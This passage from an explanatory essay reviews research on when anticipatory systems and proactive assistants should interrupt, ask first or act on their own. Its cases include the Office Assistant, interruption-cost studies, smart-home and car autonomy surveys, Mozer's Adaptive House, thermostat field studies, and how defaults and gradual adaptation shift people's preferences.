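Microsoft's researchers and product team disagree about what went wrong. According to Sinofsky, the researcher behind the technology later told *The Economist* that Office had not used enough of it. Sinofsky found this unfair, and thinks the probabilistic approach was inadequate for a product with so many commands. Neither account includes a comparison of Lumière's threshold and Office's rules among ordinary users, so the disagreement is unresolved. The slider and the estimate behind it never reached customers, who instead got settings for the Assistant's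 features, including one that turned it off.

Sinofsky remembers frequent praise for the Assistant in early tests. In an earlier Microsoft post, *More about learning from the past*, he admits that the press almost universally disliked it but says that affectionate letters were still arriving years later. Microsoft stopped turning it on by default in April 2001, according to Tom's Hardware's *Clippy, Microsoft's hapless Office assistant, was retired 25 years ago today* (2026).

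### Measuring the cost of interruption

Other researchers meanwhile studied how much interruptions disrupt people and when they do so least. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey of this work, cites an experiment from 2000 in which people found interruptions less disruptive after they had finished their main task. It also describes *bounded deferral*, in which a system holds a message while the user is busy, but only up to a time limit, so that the information doesn't go out of date. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* applies a similar trade-off to email by weighing the harm of delaying a notification against the disruption of delivering it immediately.

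Delays of a few seconds can matter too. Horvitz measured how long LookOut's users spent on a message before they opened the calendar themselves. Users spent longer on longer messages, up to a point, and LookOut used this pattern to time its offers. It could also learn an individual user's pace, or wait for a fixed period the user had chosen.

To quantify how disruptive an interruption would be for a particular person, a system needs data from that person. *BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible) describes a program that asked computer users at intervals how interruptible they were, then learned to predict how disruptive an interruption would be from their activity and circumstances. The questions are themselves interruptions, which is a real drawback, but they are limited to the training period at the start.

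### What recent agents have neglected

*When Should the Agent Speak?* (An, 2026) surveys research on when always-on assistants, such as smart glasses, should intervene. It organises the field around a version of Horvitz's rule that an assistant should intervene only if the expected benefit of acting exceeds the expected harm of interrupting. An finds two bodies of work that have "proceeded almost without citing each other". Researchers between 1999 and 2017 modelled the harm of interruption rigorously, but their systems couldn't do much once they had the user's attention. The agents of 2024 to 2026 can do a great deal, but their designers have rediscovered only parts of the problem. Some penalise false alarms, for example, and others consider mental load or breaches of etiquette, but An finds no work that combines them.

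The survey also gives a reason why more training may not solve the problem. Some mobile health apps randomise whether to intervene at a given moment and then measure the effect on a validated outcome. A general assistant has no comparable outcome, so developers who train an agent to be proactive have no agreed measure of whether an interruption was worth it. An proposes a benchmark that explicitly penalises interruptions.

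Some recent papers do draw on Horvitz's work. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper, builds directly on his treatment of timing. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) also starts from it and considers group chats, where one badly timed remark distracts several people. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues) estimates separately whether the user has a need and whether they would accept help, much as Lumière did. On a standard benchmark for proactive agents, it produced about 23 per cent fewer false alarms than strong alternatives.

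Horvitz returned to the subject as a co-author of *Great! The Next Step Is* (Andrist, Bohus and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested whether current models could tell from recordings when someone wearing a headset had finished one step of a physical task, such as binding a notebook, and was ready for the next instruction. The researchers measured the time saved and applied a strict penalty for speaking too soon, because a premature instruction can cause a mistake. No model or prompting method was clearly best, and the team judged that the technology needed to improve much more before user trials would be informative.

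In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed recent attempt to measure how much attention a question takes. They count one unit for each question, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it is avoidable, for instance because the agent could have looked up the answer. Asking a customer to confirm their only order is avoidable, but asking whether they would accept a replacement isn't, because only the customer can know.

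Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on customer-service tasks with simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. Limiting the agents to between one and three questions reduced the demand on users' attention by 36 to 73 per cent, while the agents kept 86 to 94 per cent of their task scores. A more sophisticated method, which estimated how informative each question would be and weighed this against the burden of asking it, demanded slightly more attention on average than allowing unlimited questions. Methods of this kind depend on the accuracy of their estimates.

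Zhang and colleagues simulated the users' attention too, but they checked their measure of it against human judgement. When annotators compared two conversations with the same number of questions and saw a difference in effort, they agreed with the measure 75 per cent of the time. Because users differ in how much task success a unit of attention is worth to them, the researchers report success and attention separately. For the same reason, they calculate the break-even value of attention, above which a user would be better off with the agent that asks less.

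## How people respond when a system asks, suggests or acts unasked

Nobody measured the numbers in Sal's table, such as the small nuisance of a question or the penalty for a clock that decides for her. Researchers usually gather real evidence by giving people versions of a system that do more or less unasked and comparing their reactions.

Barkhuus and Dey (2003), in *Is Context-Aware Computing Taking Control away from the User*, made an early comparison of this kind for mobile devices, distinguishing three levels. With *personalisation*, the user sets in advance how the device should behave. With *passive context-awareness*, the device detects a change in circumstances, such as a new location, and leaves the user to decide how to respond. With *active context-awareness*, the device adjusts itself. Participants felt less in control of the context-aware services than of the personalised ones,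 but often preferred the context-aware services.

People will sometimes accept a weaker sense of control. Nova (2007), in *User experience of automation on context-aware applications*, quotes the conclusion that users will accept a good deal of autonomy from an application as long as it is useful enough to make up for the loss of control. Barkhuus and Dey also thought that people who liked the active services at first might grow frustrated and eventually turn them off.

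MIT Sloan Management Review's *Smart Product Breakthroughs Depend on Customer Control* describes a much larger survey of 1,007 people in Western Europe, run with a home appliance maker and a non-profit organisation. Respondents valued the convenience and the time saved, but the loss of control reduced both adoption and satisfaction. They feared losing control over their data and, through over-reliance, over their lives in general. These fears differ somewhat from being bothered when a lamp turns on by itself, so survey answers about "control" may not predict how people react when that happens.

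### Asking at home

Chiang, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Design Space of User-System Communication for Smart-home Routine Assistants*, studied how people reacted to appliances operating around them. In a mock living room in a Taiwan laboratory, 20 people aged 20 to 33 each acted out 12 short scenes, such as waking up and wanting the light on, while a hidden operator controlled the appliances. Sometimes the right appliance came on early or late, and sometimes the wrong one came on. The simulated system asked permission, reported what it had done, or did neither. In some scenes it also announced its confidence, for example "20%" or "high".

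Participants generally wanted the system to ask or at least tell them. Most were happy for it to act without asking when its confidence was high, but wanted it to ask when confidence was low. They also wanted it to ask before doing anything risky, such as turning on the gas, but were more relaxed about mistakes they could easily reverse. These preferences are close to Horvitz's rule.

Participants departed from it in two ways. First, some judged the prediction as well as the result. When the system turned on the right appliance with only 20 per cent confidence, one participant still called the prediction wrong. Mistakes made with high confidence annoyed people most, which suggests that a system's errors will annoy people more if it displays its confidence. Second, although most participants liked the convenience of automation in theory, a few disliked the system acting for them in practice.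 One called it "quite disrespectful" when the system turned on the television without asking. Deciding on someone's behalf can therefore offend them, although the study can't show how often or how much.

A later Wizard of Oz experiment, partly funded by Samsung, looked more closely at what a considerate assistant would say. Six people aged 22 to 30 each spent about two and a half hours alone in a rented studio flat, where they cooked, exercised, shopped online or watched television. For each of them, a design student in another building watched through four cameras and typed words for the flat's smart speaker to say. The students could also have the lights, blinds, television and music adjusted. The residents believed they were talking to software.

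The students could have operated the devices without asking, but they asked every time, and the residents said they wanted to be asked. One resident was playing the guitar over background music when the speaker offered to turn the music down. He was delighted with the offer, but said the assistant should never lower the volume without his agreement, because what is loud for one person may be fine for another. A woman who accepted an offer to stop the music before a film also wanted to be asked, because on rare occasions she might want both, and having to turn the music back on would irritate her.

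These answers suggest that people can object to an action even when the prediction behind it is right. But the evidence has two weaknesses. The researchers had told the students to respect the residents' agency, which probably helps explain why the students always asked. And because the students always asked, the residents who rejected devices that act by themselves had only imagined such devices.

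The students started or steered the conversation about 30 times per session on average, and no resident reported feeling annoyed, which is surprising given the history of the Office Assistant. But the researchers interviewed each resident after revealing that a person had been behind the voice, and with that person in the room. Few people would tell a stranger that their helpful remarks had been a nuisance. The sample also had only six residents. Even if four in ten people found such an assistant annoying, about one in twenty random groups of six would include none of them.

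Narae Cha and colleagues (2020) had smart speakers ask students more or less the question in their paper's title, *Hello There! Is Now a Good Time to Talk?* The students tended to refuse when they were busy, concentrating or in a bad mood, and were more receptive just after entering a room or between activities. In the studio flat, by contrast, more than a third of the assistant's unprompted remarks came in the middle of an activity, and the residents mostly found them helpful. The two results are compatible if people's responses depend on the content of the interruption, since someone who is cooking can use the next step of the recipe but gains nothing from being asked whether it is a good time to talk.

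Commercial products have moved towards acting without asking. Amazon's Hunches feature for Alexa first made suggestions, such as turning off a light left on, and Amazon later let it act automatically for customers who allowed this. Because those customers chose the automatic version, their satisfaction with it would be weak evidence of how other people would respond.

### How much depends on the task

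People may want a system to ask before it plays music, but not before it responds to a gas leak. Henkel, Haesler and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The House That Saves Me*, using a small experimental house on a German university campus. Their 48 participants, mostly students, sorted coloured cubes as a stand-in for housework while the house announced four simulated problems in random order: a nearby gas leak, intense heat, a power cut and a dry pot plant.

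Each participant used one of three versions of the system. The first recommended what to do and left the participant to do it. The second explained its plan when the participant pressed a button, then gave them 30 seconds to cancel. The third began at once, and in the three more serious situations participants could press the button to stop and undo its actions. For the gas leak, for example, pressing the button made the system close the door and windows and turn off the fan.

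Participants wanted significantly more automation in dangerous situations than in everyday life. The version they had used made no detectable difference to this preference. Even so, 37 of the 48 did not want the house to act entirely on its own during a warning. When the problem was minor, the immediate version interrupted people less than the others did, and in later interviews some people said they would rather the house watered the plants without telling them.

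The 16 people in those interviews, aged 19 to 67, watched videos of the house. How long they thought the system should wait before acting depended on the action. For a suspected fire, the median was 7.5 seconds for closing the windows but two minutes for turning on the sprinklers, which could ruin the furniture. For buying a new air filter when the air was poor, the median was 24 hours. Eight people preferred a system that acts unless they cancel, five preferred one that waits for consent, and three could not decide. One argument for acting by default was that a person lying unconscious in a fire cannot consent.

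Danger is only part of the explanation, though. Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, surveyed 126 drivers, nearly all of them living in Germany. Respondents chose how much autonomy they would want from a car for each of 14 functions. At level 0 the driver does everything; at level 1 the car makes suggestions; at level 2 it acts after the driver approves; at level 3 it acts unless the driver objects; and at level 4 it simply acts. The averages for some of the functions were:

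| Function | Average preferred level |
|---|---|
| Give a weather update | 2.77 |
| Adapt the ambient lighting | 2.48 |
| Adjust the temperature | 1.66 |
| Overtake the vehicle ahead | 1.48 |
| Send a text message | 1.15 |
| Change the song | 1.11 |
| Start a movie | 0.53 |

Respondents would give the car slightly more freedom to overtake than to change the song. People may care more about choosing the music themselves, even though a bad song is harmless. The survey described no circumstances, so some respondents may have imagined a motorway and others a car park. They tended to give less freedom to functions they associated with safety risks, social embarrassment or loss of privacy.

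Drivers' preferences varied widely around these averages. Differences between functions accounted for only 20 per cent of the variation, and differences in how much autonomy people generally wanted accounted for another 20 per cent. The remaining 60 per cent combined individual tastes about particular functions with random noise, which the survey could not separate. Even the best default for each function would therefore be wrong for many drivers. A single slider like the one in the Lumière prototype would capture only how much autonomy each driver generally wanted.

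Zepf and colleagues also trained several statistical models to predict the preferred level from a function's characteristics. The models could roughly rank a function they had not seen before against the others, but they predicted individual answers barely better than a trivial strategy of naming every level. A designer could use the ranking for first drafts but would still have to ask the driver.

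### Feeling in control and being in control

*Felt control* is a person's sense of being in charge, which researchers measure by asking them. *Actual control* is the power to bring about or prevent an outcome, and researchers have to measure it by checking whether the person's instructions work.

People's sense of control over a system can differ from the control they actually have. One of Chiang and colleagues' participants gave the light "an extra few stares", hoping to raise the system's confidence that he or she wanted it on. The operator was following a script with preset timing, so the staring probably had no effect. The man who kept walking past his Nest thermostat had in fact switched off Auto-Away but didn't feel sure it was off.

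In the experimental house, the degree of automation made no significant difference, on average across the four situations, to how much control people felt they had. But people with the immediate version felt more in control during the gas leak than people with the 30-second countdown, and less in control during the heatwave. The immediate version had the same stop-and-undo button in both cases. Henkel and colleagues attribute the difference to whether people agreed with what the house did. Closing the windows against gas seemed obviously right, while many thought that opening the doors and windows in a heatwave was foolish or might even invite burglars.

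If this explanation is correct, better predictions can make people feel more in control without giving them more power over the system. People who agree with everything their house does have no reason to find out whether the stop button works. The question was also ambiguous because it concerned control over the *situation*. A participant might have felt in control of the gas leak because the windows were shut, regardless of who shut them.

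The distinction also matters for writing assistants, where people may worry about whether the text is still theirs. In *AToM CoWriter*, Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that estimates what a writer is struggling with from their typing, deleting and cursor movements. After 20 seconds without typing, it prepares suggestions in the background and displays a small dot, and the writer can look at the suggestions or carry on.

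In the first of two small experiments, 11 engineers from a technology company each wrote two short stories, one with this assistant and one with a chat window where they had to ask for help. They rated the proactive assistant as better for expressing themselves, but their ratings of control and ownership did not differ significantly. That is weak evidence that control was unaffected, because a test with 11 people can easily miss a real difference, and some participants complained. One called the assistant "meddlesome" but also found it helpful that it was working in the background.

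Yoshida and colleagues expected unrequested suggestions to weaken people's sense of ownership, but the ratings showed no such effect. They suggest that people who have worked on a prompt may feel obliged to use the answer, but can discard an unrequested suggestion without regret because they put no effort into getting it. They call this the "low cognitive cost of rejection" and propose that it may strengthen the sense of control.

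The experiment did not test this hypothesis. Another possible reason, given in the paper, is that requested and unrequested suggestions appeared in the same place, so people often couldn't tell them apart. A direct test would show all writers the same suggestions, require only some writers to enter a prompt first, and compare how often each group discarded the suggestions and how much in control they felt.

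Even if the hypothesis is right, it applies only to suggestions that have no effect until someone accepts them. A person can ignore an unwanted paragraph in a side panel, but has to reverse an unwanted change to the heating. Suggestions can also bother people even when they are free to ignore them. Some participants felt more time pressure when they saw the dot, and one said the unrequested story ideas made it feel as if someone had invaded their territory.

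### What people say and what they do

Most of this evidence is people's opinions, which can change when an imaginary system becomes concrete. In two workshops on future smart homes, with 32 participants in total, people at first welcomed the idea and often dismissed malfunctions as temporary technical problems. They began to see difficulties when they pictured the systems in their own homes. Similarly, some participants in Chiang and colleagues' study liked automation until the television came on.

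Observed behaviour avoids some of these problems. During the heat warning in the experimental house, several participants pressed the button to cancel or undo what the system was doing. This fits their low ratings and is stronger evidence than the ratings alone, since they objected at the time and took the trouble to act. The second AToM CoWriter experiment also recorded behaviour. Ten engineers used two versions of the assistant, only one of which took their typing patterns into account. They opened 20.5 per cent of the suggestions made within their text with that version, against 7.4 per cent with the other, yet most did not notice any difference between the two. An interview alone would have missed this. (The difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several measures, so it needs a larger trial.)

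But behaviour also needs interpreting. Opening a suggestion may show only curiosity. In the studio flat, a woman refused an offer to turn off the television. She later explained that she might have gone back to watching it, but wanted the assistant to keep offering. A log would have recorded only the refusal. Her explanation seems believable, though she too gave it in front of the person who had made the offer. The best evidence would combine records of what people did with the reasons they gave to someone who had no stake in the answer.

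The more serious limitation is that the four laboratory experiments were short. Each participant took part for between 45 minutes and five hours, including interviews. In the studio flat, the assistant spoke up about 12 times an hour. At that rate, someone at home for five waking hours a day would hear about 1,800 unprompted remarks in a month, and nobody knows how many of the six residents would still have found them pleasant. In the Taiwanese study, nine of the 11 participants who said how quickly such a system should learn their habits expected it to take no more than a week. They may have been patient with its questions because they believed the questions would soon stop.

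Longer use could also make people more willing to let a system act unasked. Someone who insists on approving every change to the lights may tire of this after a fortnight and let the system make the changes itself. It would be hard to tell from the settings whether that person has come to trust the system or has just given up. Short experiments also cannot show whether people forget how to do things themselves or stop checking what the system does.

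The participants were also unusual in that most were young, educated and at ease with technology, and many were students or engineers. They mostly used the systems alone, and one resident of the studio flat said he would want the assistant to speak less when he had company. A better study would randomly assign a wide range of households to versions that either ask first or act unasked, let the households use them without interference for several months, and record which actions they reversed and which features they turned off.

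Expecting studies to run for several months is reasonable. A study of the Nest thermostat that ended in the spring would have recorded the man with the pregnant daughter as satisfied and missed his later dissatisfaction.

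## What a system learns from corrections and from silence

The man with the pregnant daughter corrected his thermostat, and the software made the wrong inference from the correction. But on most days people leave a thermostat alone, so the software also needs a rule for days without corrections.

The usual rule is that a manual change means the system made a mistake, and no change means it was right. Nest Labs built Auto-Schedule on this rule, and researchers often use all or part of it. *CityLearn v2* (2024), on managing energy across groups of buildings, generally treats an override as a sign of discomfort. *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* (2025) takes a small number of overrides as evidence that a heating and cooling system has adapted to its occupants. *MILE* (2025) describes two similar methods for training robots, which treat the robot's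 own actions as examples to copy whenever its human supervisor doesn't step in.

The rule is convenient because people supply the data without having to answer any questions. But silence is good evidence of satisfaction only if dissatisfied people nearly always object. Suppose that a household is comfortable on 70 per cent of evenings, and never touches the thermostat on those evenings. If it changes the setting on nine out of ten uncomfortable evenings, the probability that an evening without a change was comfortable is:

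0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 0.96

If it changes the setting on only two uncomfortable evenings out of ten, the probability is:

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.74

That is hardly better than the 70 per cent from before anyone looked at the log. Nobody can tell from the log which of these households it came from, because it doesn't record the evenings when people were uncomfortable and did nothing.

### What silence can mean

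Sometimes people who leave a setting alone just haven't reacted to it yet. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019) analysed data from about 27,000 ecobee thermostats, concentrating on people who lived alone. Some corrected a setting almost immediately, but most changes came after the person had been at home with it for a while.

Others don't know how to object. In *User problems with individual temperature control in offices*, 27 office workers in 13 Finnish buildings showed researchers how they used their temperature controls. They often left the controls alone even when they were uncomfortable, and some didn't know they could adjust the temperature. *Genie* (2016), a long-term study of office thermostats, likewise found that people seldom used most of them, misunderstood how they worked, and improvised when they were uncomfortable. A thermostat's log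 doesn't record workarounds such as bringing in a fan heater.

People may also complain to somebody else instead of correcting the system. Yang, Newman and Forlizzi (2014), in *Making Sustainability Sustainable*, describe a woman with a manual thermostat who forgot to turn it up from 64°F (18°C) to her usual 70°F (21°C) when she came home. She noticed only because her husband remarked, two days in a row, that the house was cold. A thermostat that took the lack of adjustments as approval would have wrongly concluded that the couple were comfortable on both days.

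Finally, people may have given up, like the Nest owner who switched off Auto-Away and never trusted it enough to turn it back on.

Corrections are easier to interpret than silence, but they are still ambiguous. *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (2026), a review, calls an override "one observable event but not one explanation". In the *Genie* study, some thermostats changed their settings when nobody had touched them. People can also be wrong about what would be better. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot in training and took over when they thought it was doing badly. Their action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of the corrections.

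### The Adaptive House

In the 1990s Michael Mozer, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, applied the rule to a whole house. His Adaptive House was a former three-room school near Boulder, built in 1905 and renovated in 1992 with nearly five miles of wiring for sensors. Mozer thought home automation had never caught on partly because someone had to program it, and most people didn't even want to program a video recorder. *The Neural Network House* (1998) describes a home that would program itself by observing the people who lived there.

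The control software was called ACHE, short for "adaptive control of home environments". In each room it monitored the lights, fans, thermostat, brightness, temperature, sound and movement, and whether the doors and windows were open. It also had data on the hot water, the furnace, the weather, energy prices, and the time and date. It could operate 22 banks of lights, six ceiling fans, a water heater, a gas furnace, two electric heaters and 12 loudspeakers.

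Neural networks used these data to predict, for example, which rooms people would occupy over the next few hours and how much hot water they would need. ACHE also treated a room as occupied until something moved in an adjoining room that had been empty, so that people who sat still would be counted as present. The Nest's Auto-Away feature, released more than a decade later, had no such safeguard.

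Mozer wanted ACHE to keep people comfortable and to save energy. Either goal would have been easy by itself, since ACHE could have kept the house at 70°F all the time or turned everything off. To combine them, he had it minimise an expected long-run average cost:

J = average over time of [ d(xₜ) + e(uₜ) ]

Here xₜ is the state of the house at time t, including its temperature and brightness, and uₜ is ACHE's decision. The term d is the cost of the occupants' discomfort, and e is the cost of the gas and electricity. Mozer needed both in dollars to add them, so he introduced a "misery-to-dollars" conversion factor. He explored setting it by estimating how much productivity people lost when ACHE ignored their wishes, or by adjusting it over several months according to how much they were willing to pay for energy.

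ACHE had no direct measure of misery, however. It inferred discomfort only when somebody changed a setting by hand.

The first time someone entered a room, ACHE left the light off, assuming they had no preference. If they turned it on, ACHE learned that darkness caused discomfort, and next time it chose the dimmest setting. If they turned that up, it chose a brighter one on the next visit. Within three or four visits, it usually found the lowest setting the person would accept. It then occasionally "tested" them with a still dimmer light. If they didn't complain, ACHE lowered its estimate of the discomfort that the dimmer setting caused, and eventually treated that setting as the best one.

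These tests are useful because people often don't know how little they need. The woman who forgot to turn up her heating wrote in her diary that people can tolerate a wider range of temperatures than they realise. A system that never tried using less would go on wasting energy nobody wanted it to use.

But the tests work badly for people who put up with light they dislike. Suppose the usual light costs 3 cents an evening, a dimmer one costs 2 cents, and each correction adds 5 cents in discomfort and extra electricity. If someone who always dislikes the dimmer light corrects it every evening, its average cost is 2 + 5 = 7 cents, and ACHE goes back to the usual light. If they correct it only one evening in ten, its average cost is 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.5 cents, so ACHE keeps it. To get the light they want, they have to correct it on more than one evening in five. Otherwise the dimmer light becomes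 the usual one, and the next test starts from there. Two people with the same eyesight and tastes could therefore end up with different lighting because one of them corrects it more often.

Mozer reports that in simulations using real records of when people were at home, ACHE's heating control had a lower total cost, J, than three alternatives. This is evidence that the software was good at minimising J, but finding out whether J captured how comfortable people were would have required asking them. He also tested the lighting control in the house, but the paper illustrates it with a sample scenario and gives no measurements of the occupants' comfort.

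### The Nest after a year

In August and September 2013, Yang and colleagues went back to nine of the 19 households from the earlier Nest study. They interviewed 15 people, who had owned the thermostat for 12 to 21 months, and asked them to look at their schedules and energy histories.

At first, many owners checked what the Nest had learned, undid anything odd, and looked for ways to save energy. One man, who had never programmed his previous thermostat in four years, described adjusting the Nest's schedule as almost a game. After a year or more, most of those interviewed used the thermostat only to change the temperature directly. Many couldn't remember when they had last looked at the schedule or the energy history, and only two said explicitly that they still paid attention to the thermostat to save energy.

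Some people were silent because they were satisfied. The man who had enjoyed the game thought the Nest had learned his household's preferences well, so he no longer needed to think about it. But five people, from four of the nine households, were surprised by what they found when they looked at their records for the interview.

One man set his Nest to "Away" before weekends without checking what temperature that meant. It was 80°F (27°C), cooler than the 85°F (29°C) he normally used when he was out, so the air conditioner was cooling an empty house. On a Friday, another man checked on his phone that his thermostat was in Away mode, but it came back on during the weekend. A woman believed that the Nest knew what temperature she and her husband wanted at different times of day. Her husband then discovered that one of their two Nests had no schedule.

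In the two weekend cases, nobody was home to feel uncomfortable or change the setting, so the record would have looked like satisfaction whatever the thermostat did. None of these people would have discovered the problem without the interview.

Yang and colleagues suggest several reasons why people stopped checking the Nest. The novelty wore off, in one case within two months. People trusted the device, sometimes on slim evidence. One man trusted it because it was computerised and fancy, and because it lit up when he put his hand near it. Others thought of improvements and then forgot about them. One woman said she might start checking the Nest before leaving for the day, but quickly admitted she wouldn't.

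The follow-up shows that people can be content with a system largely because they don't know what it is doing. But the follow-up has no comparison group, does not estimate how much energy these households wasted, and is too small to show how common such surprises are.

### The California experiment

Finding out whether smart thermostats save energy requires a larger study with a control group. In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) analysed two field experiments with 1,385 Californian households. The households had volunteered at places such as malls, markets and festivals. About half, chosen at random, were offered a free Honeywell smart thermostat with professional installation. The others kept their existing thermostats. The data cover 18 months of hourly electricity use and daily gas use.

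The Honeywell thermostat anticipated less than the Nest. It learned how quickly the house heated and cooled, but it followed a schedule the household entered. People could override the schedule on the device or from a phone.

Installers fitted the thermostat in 73 per cent of the homes offered one. Households that accept such an offer may differ from those that don't, so the researchers compared homes by whether they were randomly offered a thermostat, then adjusted for the offered homes that didn't get one.

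The thermostats reduced electricity use by an estimated 0.09 per cent and increased gas use by an estimated 1.70 per cent, but neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. Engineering estimates for similar Californian homes had predicted savings of 1.3 per cent on electricity and 4.0 per cent on gas. The gas result rules out a 4.0 per cent saving. The electricity result is less conclusive because its margin of error is about 4 per cent in either direction. However, on the 18 days when the utility issued an alert about peak demand, the thermostats reduced electricity use by about 4 per cent.

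Brandon and colleagues examined nearly four million events recorded by the thermostats in 372 homes to find out why the savings were missing. Nearly everyone had programmed a schedule, usually on the day of installation. The average settings were 64°F (18°C) for heating and 79°F (26°C) for cooling, which should use slightly less energy than the settings the US Department of Energy recommends. But people overrode their schedules 1.7 times a day on average, mostly to make the house warmer in cold weather or cooler in hot weather. The phone app made it just as easy to turn the heating down when leaving home, but people more often adjusted the temperature for comfort.

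The researchers conclude that these overrides undid the savings. That is plausible but unproven, because nobody recorded the temperature settings in the control group, and those households may have adjusted their old thermostats just as often. The comparisons within the treatment group are also mixed. Households that scheduled more temperature changes than the median used about 8 per cent less gas than the control group, but households with fewer overrides than the median did not use significantly less. Only the heaviest overriders, roughly the top tenth, used significantly more. Brandon and colleagues caution against treating any of these differences as causal, since people who program carefully may be thrifty in other ways.

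### Why the remedies differ

A system that takes silence for consent has a wrong estimate of d, the discomfort term in Mozer's formula, or of whatever else the user would object to. The Californian overrides raise a different problem, because they made people's discomfort clear and the meter recorded the energy used. The remaining dispute was over how much weight to give comfort relative to energy, which sensor data cannot settle.

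A system could interpret silence more accurately by ignoring periods when nobody was at home, or when the user had no way of knowing what it had done. It could also estimate how likely a dissatisfied person is to object, instead of assuming that they always will. *MILE* does something similar for robots by modelling when people intervene. In simulations, this improved learning, especially when there were few interventions to learn from.

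Yang and colleagues propose ways to get input from users who give the thermostat no feedback. A schedule could expire after a while, or the thermostat could ask people to choose between their current schedule and a more efficient one. It could also recommend a specific change, estimate the savings, and let the user accept with one tap. They didn't test these ideas, and all of them would require some of the attention that automation is supposed to save.

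More evidence would not have made the Californian households save energy. They chose 64°F when they programmed the thermostat, but wanted it warmer on a cold evening. They may have been too optimistic about how cold a house they could live in when they set the schedule, so the override was not necessarily a lapse from their considered judgement. If they wanted comfort, the thermostat worked well for them and only the forecast of energy savings was wrong. If they really did want to save energy, the remedy is to help them do so, for example by showing the cost of an override when they make it, or by letting them set a monthly budget in advance. Making overrides difficult would probably save energy too, but it would reduce people's authority over their own homes.

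Making it easier to object gives a system better information about what people dislike, but it also makes it easier to abandon an energy-saving schedule. The Honeywell thermostat included a partial compromise: it offered to make a temporary change permanent if the change saved energy, but not if it used more. People can still override the schedule under this design, but it favours corrections that save energy, and users should know that.

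It can be hard to tell which problem a system has, or whether it has one. Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, encouraged randomly chosen households to turn on a thermostat feature that responds automatically to electricity prices. It reduced air conditioning during the most expensive part of the afternoon and let homes get warmer than people preferred, mainly where someone was usually home during the day. People rarely overrode the feature, and the researchers infer that households were willing to accept slightly more discomfort to save money.

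The households that rarely overrode the system may well have been consenting, since they had turned the feature on themselves. But the Nest owners rarely intervened either, and some of them had no idea what their thermostats were doing. A study could test this by sending some of the households, chosen at random, a message before each adjustment with a button to cancel it. If they cancelled hardly more often than the others overrode, consent would be the more likely explanation for the rare overrides.

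## How anticipation can change what people want

People may also leave a thermostat alone because they have come to like the temperature it chose. An anticipatory system can change what people choose in at least four ways. It can set a default that they leave alone. It can expose them to something until they get used to it. It can suggest an answer before they have a view, so that they settle on something close to it. And it can handle a matter so reliably that they no longer get the chance to find out what they want.

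Someone who keeps a default setting may still want something else, and would say so if asked, so keeping it does not always mean that their preferences have changed. The clearest evidence of a change is what people choose after the system is removed, but few studies have examined this.

### Keeping a default

Researchers have studied defaults far more than the other three. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, that compared opting in with opting out. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average. For yes-or-no choices, that came to about 27 percentage points. Unpublished failures don't seem to explain the result, since a statistical check suggested that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing.

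Effects varied widely around that average, though. The default significantly raised uptake in 46 of the 58 comparisons, made no significant difference in ten, and lowered uptake in two. Effects were stronger for consumer choices and weaker for environmental ones, which probably include thermostat settings. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) likewise describes recent findings as smaller and less consistent than the famous early ones.

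Jachimowicz and colleagues also found that defaults worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as the way things already were. A learned heating schedule could easily be seen as both, since the manufacturer can present it as good advice and as the household's own habit.

Brown, Johnstone and colleagues (2013), in *Testing the effect of defaults on the thermostat settings of OECD employees*, varied the default thermostat settings in an office building of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) during one winter and recorded the temperatures employees chose over six weeks. Lowering the default by 1 °C lowered the chosen temperature by 0.38 °C on average. The researchers attributed 65 per cent of this drop, or about 0.25 °C, to the employees' own behaviour.

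Lowering the default by 2 °C produced a smaller reduction than lowering it by 1 °C. A plausible reason is that a room 2 °C cooler is uncomfortable enough to make people choose their own setting. The working-paper version of the study also found that the default had less effect on employees who had been more inclined to adjust their thermostats beforehand. Mozer's tests with dimmed lights would have had a similar bias.

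The experiment doesn't show that anyone came to want a cooler office. In *Nudgeable, to a degree*, a study of default temperatures in university residence halls, some residents kept the default because they didn't believe they could change it. A default also doesn't always affect what people say they want. In an experiment described by Corvinus University, a default temperature alone made no meaningful difference to students' choices, while reading expert guidance lowered their preferred temperature from 21.5 °C to 20.5 °C. Students who received both the guidance and the default chose a higher temperature than those who received only the guidance, and the researchers suspect that the default put some of them off.

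The effects of changing a default can last. Decision Science News' *Measuring the benefits of changing default printer settings* describes an experiment at a large Swedish university, where two economists switched the printers' default from single-sided to double-sided. Paper use fell by 15 per cent, and the effect had not shrunk after six months. The experiment doesn't show whether anyone came to prefer double-sided pages, which the economists could have learned only by switching the default back.

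### Getting used to it

Adaptation can carry people further than one change of default, because each new step starts from wherever the last one left them. Suppose that someone prefers 21 °C and objects only when the room is more than 0.5 °C away from what they currently prefer. Each week the thermostat holds the room 0.4 °C below that preference, and by the end of the week the person has adapted by half of the gap:

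new preference = old preference − 0.5 × 0.4 = old preference − 0.2

| Week | Preference at the start | Room | Preference at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0 °C | 20.6 °C | 20.8 °C |
| 2 | 20.8 °C | 20.4 °C | 20.6 °C |
| 3 | 20.6 °C | 20.2 °C | 20.4 °C |
| 10 | 19.2 °C | 18.8 °C | 19.0 °C |

After ten weeks the person prefers 19 °C and has never objected, because the room was never more than 0.4 °C away from the temperature they preferred at the time. A sudden cut of 2 °C would have brought a complaint on the first day. The same small steps would also have brought a complaint if the person hadn't adapted, because by the second week the room would have been 0.6 °C too cold for someone who still preferred 21 °C.

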